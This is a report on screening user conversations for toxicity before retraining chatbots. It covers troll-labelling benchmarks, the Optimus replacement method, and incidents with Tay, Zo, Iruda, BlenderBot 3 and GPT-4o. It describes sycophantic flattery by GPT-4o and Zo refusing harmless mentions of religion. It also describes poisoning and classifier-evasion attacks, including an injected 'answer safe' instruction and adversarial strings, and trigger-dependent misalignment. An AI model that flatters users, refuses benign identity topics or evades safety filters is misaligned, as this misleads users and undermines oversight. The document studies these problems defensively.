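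### Judging users by all their messages

Shuster and colleagues found that BlenderBot 3 users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. A borderline message is therefore more likely to be toxic if its writer has been abusive before. A developer who keeps a pseudonym for each user can take that history into account.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a benchmark called SafetyMix. Each simulated user submits about ten messages and marks each one safe or unsafe. Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote the messages, half of them to be hard to classify. About a tenth are unsafe. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 messages, some with false labels, and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. They didn't train a chatbot, so the results mainly concern developers who build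 or update a filter from users' feedback.

Helpers in SafetyMix label their messages correctly. There are six types of troll:

- Ordinary trolls write ordinary messages and give 80% of them the wrong label.
- Master trolls do the same with messages that are hard to classify.
- Lazy trolls give 80% of their messages a random label, which is right about half the time.
- Safe trolls mark everything safe.
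- Unsafe trolls mark everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls write only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all safe.

All the removal methods target labels that seem wrong. The researchers split the batch into several parts and, for each part, trained a model on the others and used it to predict the label of every message in that part. Message-level removal deletes each message where the prediction and the user's label disagree. User-level removal deletes all messages from any user whose share of disagreements exceeds a set limit. Combined removal deletes all messages from the users with the highest shares of disagreements, then any remaining messages with a disagreement.

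A softer method gives each message *x* a trust score:

score(*x*) = *α* *f*(*x*) + (1 − *α*) *g*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, and *g*(*x*) is the average of *f* over the same user's other messages. The developer removes messages with low scores. Suppose a user marks a message safe and the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. With *α* at 0.5, the message scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but only 0.45 if they average 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the message in the first case and remove it in the second.

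When *α* is 1, the formula leaves out the user's other messages and is equivalent to message-level removal. Ju and colleagues write that this happens when *α* is 0, but in their formula the result for a message would then depend entirely on the user's other messages. This is probably a slip, but anyone who reuses the method should check which way round *α* works.

The table shows the classifier's error rate when half the users were trolls of one type. The rate gives safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would produce 50%. The last column shows the result of removing exactly the right messages.

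| Trolls | No treatment | Message-level removal | User-level removal | Combined removal | Trust score | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
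| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Combined removal did best, or tied for best, against every type of troll except gaslight trolls. Removing whole users was usually no better than removing single messages, because most trolls label some messages correctly and the classifier had few examples to learn from. Against ordinary trolls, combined removal caught 83% of the troll messages, but 46% of the messages it removed were not troll messages.

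Against gaslight trolls, every removal method did worse than no treatment. If a tenth of the helpers' messages were unsafe, as is usual, a batch of 200 would have about 100 unsafe messages marked safe and only ten marked unsafe. A model trained on such a batch will often reproduce the trolls' labels. Message-level removal found just 12% of the troll messages, and 71% of the messages it deleted were not troll messages.

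User-level removal removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and no others, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. This result is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that the researchers chose each method's settings using only 24 additional messages, some of which apparently also came from trolls.

Of the troll types, gaslight trolls most resemble people who plant coded hate in deployment data. Chatbot users don't usually label their own messages, so the developer treats whatever they write as acceptable unless the filter flags it. The developer has one advantage over the methods in SafetyMix because the filter can be trained on data other than the contaminated batch.

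Ju and colleagues tried this on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. They scored each message with an existing safety classifier and combined that score with the average score of the same user's other messages. For several values of *α*, the combined score identified bad messages more accurately than the message's own score did. The test was small, and crowdworkers had judged whether each message was a good response, so the bad messages included off-topic and nonsensical ones as well as toxic ones.

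In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) also ran a larger test of user-level removal on real feedback. They used 94,428 likes and dislikes from BlenderBot 3's users to train a model that predicts whether a message is good. Dropping users whose ratings looked too unreliable raised the model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 ratings from paid workers instead gave 88.8%, so a much smaller set of reliable labels helped far more than removing unreliable users.

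When Xu and colleagues retrained the full chatbot, they also discarded good examples from anyone who had written something unsafe. If a woman swore at the chatbot's first draft of a letter to her landlord, for example, this rule would discard the good second draft too. Many such examples are worth keeping. In conversations where the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of messages, paid workers judged 77% of the bot's replies good, compared with 86% in other conversations. But the bot's replies were inappropriate four times as often in the flagged conversations (2.4% compared with 0.6%), so the rule does remove a riskier group of examples.

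### How user-level rules multiply errors

Judging users can greatly enlarge the gaps between groups that audits have found in classifiers. Nobody has measured this effect on chatbot users, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how large it could be. Suppose a developer removes everyone who gets at least three flags in ten messages. If the classifier's errors are independent and its false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of removing a harmless user is:

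1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰ − 10*f*(1 − *f*)⁹ − 45*f*²(1 − *f*)⁸

With a false-positive rate of 3%, the developer removes 0.28% of harmless users. With a rate of 9%, which could be the rate for speakers of a particular dialect, the developer removes 5.4%, about 19 times the share. The developer also discards all of the removed users' messages, including the recipes and job applications that a message-level filter would have kept.

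The loss is larger if the errors fall mainly on certain people. Suppose a tenth of the dialect's speakers banter in a way that triggers the filter 63% of the time, and the rest trigger it at the usual 3% rate. The average is still 9%, but the rule now removes about 10% of the dialect's harmless speakers, including nearly everyone who banters.

By the same arithmetic, judging users instead of single messages helps most against persistent abusers whose hate the classifier sometimes recognises. If someone writes only toxic messages and the classifier recognises 30% of them, the rule removes that person 62% of the time. If the classifier recognises only 10%, the rule removes them 7% of the time, which is worse than deleting single messages. The rule therefore does little against well-disguised hate, and an adversary can avoid it entirely by opening a new account after every two messages.

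A count of flags can also misrepresent what a person has been doing. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He used 1.5 million user messages from the LMSYS logs to compare OpenAI's endpoint with a list of patterns for hostility and pressure aimed at the chatbot. They checked 223 messages that the endpoint had flagged for harassment or hate but the list had missed. Only 8.1% were aimed at the chatbot, and most of the others asked it to produce toxic content, such as racist jokes. A developer might want to treat someone who insults the chatbot differently from someone who keeps asking for racist jokes, but a count of flags doesn't distinguish them.

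Some flags may reflect the chatbot's failures. Zeng and colleagues found that insults and threats accumulated over a session, and that hostility was more likely right after the chatbot apologised. This is only an association, but it suggests that the chatbot keeps getting things wrong for some users with several flags. Repetition can also inflate a user's count, since 37.4% of the flagged messages were exact copies of earlier flagged ones. A developer could reduce this by counting each distinct text once per user.

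### Replacing toxic replies

Another approach keeps the hostile message and gives the chatbot a better answer to learn from. Xu and colleagues tested several versions on a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, using a safety classifier to find unsafe replies that the bot had given to the public. One version trained the bot against those replies by lowering the probability of each token in an unsafe reply relative to a likely alternative. Another replaced the unsafe reply with a canned one that calls the subject sensitive and suggests talking about something else.

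The quality score below is the share of replies that a model trained on human ratings classified as good. The last column covers the most hostile of four groups of conversations.

| Additional training | Quality score | Safe replies to hostile users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Against unsafe replies | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| One canned reply | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Canned replies that name the topic | 87.7% | 99.4% |
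| Canned replies that name the topic, plus training against them in safe conversations | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Training against unsafe replies barely improved safety and often made the bot incoherent. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned which replies to avoid but not what to say instead. Training it to give one canned reply that changed the subject made it safe, but it gave that reply far too often. Varying the reply's wording helped, and so did training on safe conversations in which changing the subject was wrong.

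The safety figures are probably too high because the same classifier selected the toxic examples and evaluated the results, as in Weeks and colleagues' experiments.

*Optimus*, which Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues presented at a security conference in June 2026, tests whether replacement can make up for a classifier's misses. The method has four steps:

1. A toxicity classifier flags exchanges in the training data.
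2. The developer replaces each flagged reply, either with a canned line or with an empathetic reply that a language model writes to fit the conversation.
3. The chatbot trains on the amended data.
4. The chatbot trains again on pairs of replies to the same message, learning to prefer the replacement to the toxic original.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model on comparisons. For a context *c*, a replacement *h* and a toxic reply *t*, training maximises the average of

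log *σ*(*β* log[*π*(*h* | *c*) / *π*₀(*h* | *c*)] − *β* log[*π*(*t* | *c*) / *π*₀(*t* | *c*)])

where *π* is the chatbot, *π*₀ is a frozen copy from before this step, and *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The value rises when the chatbot makes the replacement more likely, and the toxic reply less likely, than the frozen copy does. The setting *β* limits how far the chatbot moves from the copy. Cheruvu and colleagues hoped that learning this contrast from the flagged pairs would also make the chatbot avoid toxic replies like those the classifier had missed.

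The researchers mixed toxic exchanges into friendly dialogues in which paid workers each played a character. In one experiment, 30% of the training data was offensive, with insults, threats and hate speech. In another, 10% was toxic in ways that are harder to recognise without context. Some of the toxic replies in that experiment agreed with a toxic message, some expressed a biased opinion about a person or group, and some ignored signs that the user was in distress.

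Llama 2 was the hardest of three chatbots to protect. After training only on clean data, it gave toxic replies to 8.8% of toxic prompts in the offensive experiment and 13.1% in the context-dependent one. Adding the toxic material raised these response toxicity rates to 50.8% and 59.6%. The table shows the rates after each treatment with three classifiers. For the first classifier, the researchers asked Llama 2 itself whether it was safe to continue each conversation.

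| Toxic data | Classifier | Deletion only | Canned replacement | Contextual replacement | Canned, with preference training | Contextual, with preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Llama 2 | 28.2% | 0.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Offensive | OpenAI's endpoint | 38.0% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 2.8% | 15.4% |
| Offensive | Perspective | 29.0% | 1.9% | 14.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Context-dependent | Llama 2 | 44.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
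| Context-dependent | OpenAI's endpoint | 53.0% | 14.4% | 19.5% | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| Context-dependent | Perspective | 51.7% | 13.7% | 16.9% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

Deletion never brought toxicity down to the level of a chatbot trained on clean data. Replacement reached that level in 6 of the 12 cases, and the full method in 11. In the remaining case, which combined OpenAI's endpoint with contextual replies, 15.4% of replies to toxic prompts were still toxic under the full method. For the two smaller chatbots, replacement alone reached the clean-data level in every case.

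The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier that judged the replies missed about 40% of toxic ones in its own tests. It was also trained on the same kinds of toxic data as the chatbots, so it might miss new kinds.

### When the classifier has a blind spot

The overall rates don't show the large differences between kinds of toxicity. The next table gives each classifier's recall in the context-dependent experiment, followed by response toxicity rates with contextual replacement alone and with preference training added.

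| Kind of toxic reply | OpenAI recall | Replacement | With preference training | Perspective recall | Replacement | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased opinion | 83.7% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 50.5% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Agreement with a toxic message | 69.5% | 19.1% | 8.2% | 84.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Ignoring distress | 36.5% | 34.3% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 31.8% | 19.0% |

With either classifier, the chatbot's most common kind of toxicity was the kind that the classifier was least likely to recognise. Preference training reduced every kind but worked less well where recall was low. After the full treatment, about a fifth of replies to distressed users were still harmful in this way.

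Cheruvu and colleagues then lowered the classifier's recall for one kind of toxicity at a time. The overall response toxicity rate was 13.6% when the classifier missed 85% of the biased opinions and 9.8% when it missed 85% of the replies that ignored distress, compared with 13.1% for clean data. But the rate was 46% when it missed 85% of the replies that agreed with toxic messages, the largest category, and still 28.3% when it caught 45% of them. They conclude that the method tolerates extreme bias in the classifier, but this is true only for the two less common kinds of toxicity.

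This exception matters for hate because agreeing with a hateful message is one of the easiest ways for a chatbot to be hateful without using a slur. The lowest recall in this test was 15%, above the 2.7% that Lin and colleagues measured for Perspective on messages to Vicuna.

### Adversaries who know the method

Cheruvu and colleagues also tested Optimus against attacks by people who know how it works. The first attack used a language model to reword toxic exchanges so that the classifier would miss them, but it reduced recall by less than 3%, so it hardly tested the later steps. The second added an instruction telling the classifier to answer that the text was safe. This failed because the developer's own instruction came after the text. With that instruction only at the start, recall would have fallen by 38%.

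A stronger adversary had full access to the classifier and used it to compute a string of characters that made toxic text look safe. The classifier then missed more than half of the toxic exchanges, but the full method still brought the response toxicity rate down to 7.9%, below the rate for clean data. By contrast, the rate was still 28.3% when the classifier missed 55% of the replies that agreed with toxic messages. One possible reason is that the strings caused misses across every kind of toxic exchange, so the chatbot was still trained on some replacements for each kind. The strings may also have weakened the attack itself, since the rate without any defense was 47% instead of about 59%. Misses on coded hate are more concentrated, because a classifier that doesn't know a euphemism may miss every use of it.

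An adversary can also target the model that writes the replacements. The researchers got it to write toxic replacements for 10.5% of the toxic messages by adding strings to them. The response toxicity rate was then 17.3% with the full method, compared with 50.1% without it. Canned lines aren't vulnerable to this attack, because no model writes them.

The most relevant test for deployment data repeated Weeks and colleagues' attacks on DD-BART, the smaller of their two chatbots, with toxic messages reworded to get past a filter. On toxic prompts, the response toxicity rate was 54.8% without a defence, 18.1% when the developer filtered both the training data and the chatbot's replies, and 0.64% with Optimus. Against the trigger-word attack, Optimus reduced the rate from 62.2% to 0.04%. The reductions are large, but the test used the same simulated users as the original experiments, and the one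 small chatbot tested may be easier to repair than a modern assistant.

### What replacement costs

Ordinary training on 22,000 examples took 1.2 hours on two high-end processors. With Optimus, flagging messages, writing the replacements and training took 4.1 hours in total. This is practical for a small chatbot, but the extra steps would take much more computing time for a large one.

The chatbot also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary conversation. On harmless test dialogues from the offensive experiment, Llama 2's perplexity was 4.3 after training on clean data, 5.3 after training on the toxic mixture, and about 6 after the full treatment. Automated scores for how well its replies fitted the conversation hardly changed. Contextual replacements usually scored slightly better than canned ones, which may be a reason to accept their higher toxicity rates. These scores don't measure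 how often a chatbot changes the subject unnecessarily, which was the main problem with Xu and colleagues' single canned reply.

False positives may do more harm with replacement than with deletion. If a classifier wrongly flags friendly banter in African American English, deletion removes one training example. Optimus would instead train the chatbot to answer the same friendly opening with an apology or a lecture about respect, and preference training would then make the original reply less likely. In dialog-based learning, that reply is the user's own message, so the chatbot would learn to avoid the way the user talks. None of these experiments measured this effect. The Llama 2 classifier flagged only 2% to 3% of the harmless dialogues, but these were written by paid workers playing characters, who probably use less slang than real users do.

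The models are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, the researchers used an earlier version of OpenAI's endpoint, and Perspective is about to close. Newer models could flag more of the toxic exchanges and write better replacements. Current assistants also go through much more safety training, and it is unknown whether a batch of toxic conversations would damage them as easily or whether preference training would repair them as effectively.

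### Lower weights and labels

If a long reply contains one hateful sentence, a developer may want to keep the rest. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proposes StarDSS, a method for doing this. A guard model scores the reply segment by segment as it unfolds, and training then reinforces the safe segments and suppresses the unsafe ones. The paper reports substantial safety improvements against several threats.

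StarDSS still relies on the guard model to recognise toxicity, and it did badly when Cheruvu and colleagues tested it on the context-dependent data. The response toxicity rate was 54.3%, compared with 59.6% without any defence. The researchers attribute this to the guard model's difficulty in recognising toxic segments. But one of the three training runs failed altogether, and in a successful run the chatbot's perplexity was about 229, so high that it was almost useless for conversation. They used the recommended settings, but StarDSS was a rival to their own method, and better settings might have made the test fairer.

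Labelling a toxic message also keeps it in the data, and in Weeks and colleagues' experiments it worked about as well as deletion. A newer version, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training example, and leaves the instruction out when people use the chatbot. Training the model to be rude when asked is meant to make it less likely to become rude in general.

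*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by training Qwen2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on 24,000 toxic but persuasive replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The researchers tried five instructions, and four made the model less harassing than an existing method did. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than asking for a harassing one. Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation service didn't work, perhaps because it describes the toxicity less directly.

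Every reply in that experiment was toxic, so the researchers could add the instruction to all of them. With real conversations, a developer would need a classifier to decide which messages to label, and the toxic messages it missed would enter the training data unlabelled. A message flagged by mistake would at least stay in the data. But if the classifier often labelled friendly messages in one dialect as mean, the chatbot might learn to use that dialect only when asked to be mean.

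A label can also act as a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under a system prompt telling them they were malicious and evil. Earlier work had found that this kind of prompt reduced misalignment in standard tests, but these models still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. A chatbot trained on labelled insults might likewise become abusive under an instruction that nobody had tested.

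## What deployed chatbots have shown

It's hard to tell why a deployed chatbot failed in public, because companies rarely disclose which toxic messages users sent or which ones the filter missed. Researchers know both in an experiment, where they plant the toxic messages themselves. A chatbot may produce hateful text because it learned from abusive users, because someone told it to repeat the words, or because its original training data contained similar text. Filtering users' conversations before training can prevent only the first of these causes.

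### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline 16 hours later. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Some were racist or misogynistic, and one denied the Holocaust. There is little evidence that Tay learned much from its users, although it is now the standard example of a chatbot that learned hate from them.

Many of Tay's worst tweets were copies of what users had written. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever came next. A live filter on Tay's replies could have stopped these tweets, but a training filter would not have, because Tay could post the words without learning them first.

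Other offensive tweets were not copies. In an otherwise ordinary conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours, Tay also both called feminism a cancer and said that it loved feminism. The Verge thought Tay seemed to be learning from some of the abuse. But Tay could also have assembled such replies from its original material. Tay's FAQ, quoted by BetaNews, described that material as mainly anonymised public data, along with text by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

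Later accounts disagree about how much Tay learned. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, from March 2016, described the extent of its learning as unclear. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a case study from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users skewed Tay's dataset with the "repeat after me" command, and Tay then repeated the abuse unprompted to innocent users. Testing this would require Tay's tweets and the messages it received, in order, to see whether a hateful idea became more common in its unprompted tweets after users began sending it. But Microsoft deleted many of the most offensive tweets.

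In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability it had overlooked. The company didn't name the vulnerability or say whether Tay's underlying model changed during the chatbot's 16 hours online.

Microsoft said it had built in a lot of filtering before the release, and the FAQ described the original data as cleaned and filtered. Tay also gave canned answers on a few subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. But neither the statement nor the FAQ describes a filter between users' tweets and whatever Tay learned from them. Tay therefore can't show how well such a filter works, and may not even show what happens without one.

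If Tay did learn during the day, Microsoft had almost no time to screen anything first. Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, has a person approve any new knowledge before a bot retains it for all users. Its chief executive said in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (July 2018) that organised trolls had tried several times to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku and failed. This is the company's own account, and a person couldn't approve everything new that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might learn.

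### Zo

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016 and programmed it to avoid politics and religion. But in a 2017 conversation with a BuzzFeed News reporter who had asked about healthcare, Zo said in its fourth message that the Quran was "very violent".

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare and that it had acted to eliminate them. It had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so trolls are a less likely explanation than for Tay. It also said that Zo's personality came from public conversations and some private chats. The remark could have come from those conversations, since classifiers often miss hostile generalisations that contain no slurs, but one reply isn't enough to confirm this.

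A year later, a writer for Quartz found the opposite error in Zo. When she told it "I get bullied sometimes", it replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she added "for being Muslim", it refused to discuss religion. It also brushed her off when she mentioned a song played at her bar mitzvah, but responded casually to "We have church on Sunday". A flagged term triggered the refusal regardless of context, and if she persisted, Zo left the conversation.

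The two messages about bullying differed only in the mention of an identity, as in Dixon and colleagues' sentence templates, so that mention must have caused the refusal. But one person's informal test doesn't give a false-positive rate. Zo's reactions to some terms softened soon after Quartz asked Microsoft about them. Microsoft declined to comment on why Zo had reacted to "bar mitzvah".

Together, the two reports show that a chatbot can insult a religion and also refuse to talk to its followers. Neither shows that Microsoft used the same rules to choose training data, though the company said Zo learned from its conversations with people.

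A live filter like Zo's can damage deployment data even if the training filter is perfect. The stored conversation about bullying contains the user's harmless message and the chatbot's dismissive reply. A toxicity classifier would probably pass both. A later version trained on the chatbot's replies would learn to dismiss Muslims who mention bullying. The developer would also have fewer good conversations with Muslim users to train on, because Zo ended them early.

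### Iruda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. In early January 2021, users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and the country's privacy regulator opened an investigation.

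The regulator found that Scatter Lab had built Iruda from private messages that people had submitted to two of the company's other apps, Text At and Science of Love. Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* puts the total at about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users. In April 2021 the regulator fined the company for eight violations of privacy law. It found, among other things, that Scatter Lab had used the messages without deleting or encrypting personal details.

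That ruling documents only a failure to protect privacy. It doesn't establish whether Scatter Lab ran the messages through a toxicity classifier, how many of them were hateful, or whether Iruda's users provoked the offensive replies.

Iruda's design makes the source of those replies easier to guess. The regulator found that Iruda selected its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. If a hateful sentence stayed in that collection, Iruda could send it to a user word for word. If one sentence in 10,000 were hateful and a filter caught 90% of those, about 1,000 would remain, and Iruda would probably send some of them to its 750,000 users.

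Even a perfect filter on single sentences wouldn't have been enough, because a harmless sentence can become hateful when a chatbot picks it as the answer to a new question. Developers would have to check each reply together with its question, which they can do only after somebody has asked it.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022 and published far more about its plans than Microsoft or Scatter Lab had. Meta retrained the model only in large batches, which gave the team time to screen conversations. Microsoft may not have had that time with Tay.

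Shuster and colleagues planned to use training methods that could withstand hostile users. Ju and colleagues tested these methods on SafetyMix and a small sample of BlenderBot 3's conversations. Shuster and colleagues also planned to publish the conversations and updated versions of the model so that other researchers could check the results.

BlenderBot 3 gave some offensive replies within days of its release. On 8 August 2022 Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, reported that users had given feedback on some 260,000 of its messages and flagged 0.11% of them, or nearly 300, as inappropriate. The true share may have been higher, because a user who has deliberately provoked a hateful reply has little reason to report it.

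These replies came before any retraining on public conversations, so toxic messages that a training filter missed can't have caused them. BlenderBot 3 also had sources of new text that a training filter doesn't screen. It could search the internet, and it stored short summaries of what each user told it. For instance, it might turn a remark about a black cat into "I have a black cat" and use that in a later reply.

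In June 2023, Xu and colleagues presented BlenderBot 3x, an update of BlenderBot 3 trained on conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to take part. The team screened users as well as individual messages. They reported that the new version gave safer replies in difficult conversations and that people preferred talking to it. This is the best public evidence that a company can retrain a chatbot on conversations with the public without it becoming offensive as Tay did. But the team changed several things at once, so the comparison with the old version doesn't show how much the screening contributed.

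### The GPT-4o rollback

A chatbot can also learn bad behaviour from feedback that contains nothing toxic. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

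OpenAI had changed several parts of the training at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If training adds the ratings with a weight *w*, the totals are:

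candid: 0.8 + 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.5 + 0.9*w*

The candid reply has the higher total when *w* is below 0.6. Above 0.6, training favours flattery, even though the replies and their ratings are the same.

A toxicity classifier would have helped little, because a reply that praises a bad idea is usually polite. OpenAI's other checks failed too. The model did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

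OpenAI didn't report that the update made ChatGPT hateful, but a model that learns to agree with angry users might also agree with their prejudices. In the Optimus experiments, replies that agreed with a toxic message did the most damage when the classifier missed them. OpenAI also didn't publish a version of the update trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

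### Project Lily

OpenAI also pays people to rate ChatGPT's replies in real conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on 14 September that hundreds of contractors read users' prompts for the company, and sometimes the whole conversation. The report drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that contractors summarise what the user wanted, then criticise several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rate each from one to seven. Their work is meant to make ChatGPT less flattering and more restrained, with fewer emojis. Paid raters could correct the kind of bias that ordinary users' ratings introduced in 2025, but they may bring biases of their own. One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted each other, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly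 read by humans to improve responses*. A preference for professional language might also lead raters to mark down a reply that matches a user's dialect or banter, though nobody has reported testing this.

Before contractors see a conversation, OpenAI's Privacy Filter masks personal details in it, as Data Privacy + Security Insider explained when OpenAI released the tool for wider use in April 2026. The filter doesn't screen for toxicity, so it leaves in a racist joke that names nobody.

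OpenAI told 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that the Privacy Filter can also miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. The contractors also receive a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which can include a location, but they don't see usernames.

It isn't clear whether a toxicity classifier screens these conversations before raters see them. Tom's Hardware describes the project as separate from OpenAI's manual safety checks, so the ratings shouldn't be treated as an audit of what a toxicity filter missed. A rater who sees the whole exchange could notice a reply that is hateful only in context, but the project's reported aims concern the style and usefulness of replies.

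The public reaction was mostly about consent. The setting that allows OpenAI to train on chats is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and off by default for business and educational customers. Tom's Hardware notes that switching it off doesn't affect earlier chats. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever told users explicitly that contractors might read their prompts, the company didn't answer directly, but later pointed to a page that mentions human review to "improve model performance".

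Opt-out settings affect the training data before any classifier does. People who discuss their religion or sexuality with a chatbot may be more likely to opt out than people who ask for recipes. If so, harmless conversations that mention those identities would already be scarce before the filter mistakenly removed some of them.

### What the companies disclose

The largest developers all acknowledge training on some user conversations, but they say much less about how they screen them for hate. OpenAI gave one of the clearest descriptions in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. It listed information from users among the training data and said that it used its moderation endpoint and other safety classifiers to help keep harmful content out. Its only example of harmful content was sexual material, including material involving minors, and it gave no threshold for hate. Anyone can query the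 endpoint, so an adversary can test messages against a version of at least one classifier that OpenAI uses.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 listed data from users who had opted in among the sources of training data. It named classification as one method of cleaning training data but didn't explain what the classifiers looked for. Anthropic told 404 Media in September 2026 that people also review some of these users' conversations, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

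Google warns in its Gemini help pages that human reviewers read some conversations, and that it can keep those for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists user interactions as part of the training data and safety filtering as part of preparing that data, but doesn't explain how the filtering treats hateful content in conversations.

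In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on Europeans' questions to Meta AI and on adults' public posts. It said it would not use private messages between friends and family, the kind of text Scatter Lab had used for Iruda. Meta said it filtered the data for Llama 4, released the same month, but published no error rates for the filter.

xAI's model card for its chatbot Grok 4, from August 2025, was similarly brief. It listed data from users and said that xAI used classification to improve the quality and safety of its training data. A month earlier, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo other users' posts, including extremist ones. By that account, the hateful text reached Grok as part of the conversation it was replying to, so a training filter couldn't have stopped it.

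None of these documents gives a toxicity filter's recall on the company's own conversations or its false-positive rate, overall or by dialect. They also don't specify whether the company discards a whole conversation because of one flagged message, or how often reviewers overrule the classifier. No large developer appears to have published these figures. The system cards do report how often finished models produce hateful replies in tests, but those rates also depend on all the later safety training.

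Companies can measure this sort of error on real traffic. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers designed mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons would increase refusals on its traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That was a live filter for a different danger, but companies could measure a training filter in the same way.

The cost needn't be prohibitive either. In the earlier example, which used invented rates, reviewers had to read about 92,000 of the conversations a filter had kept to estimate residual toxicity to within about 10%. If contractors earn $50 an hour, roughly the reported rate for Project Lily, and each checks 100 conversations in an eight-hour day, the whole sample would cost about $370,000, and 500 contractors could finish it in two days. Comparing dialects would take more work, because someone would have to identify each message's dialect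 and the reviewers would need to know it well.
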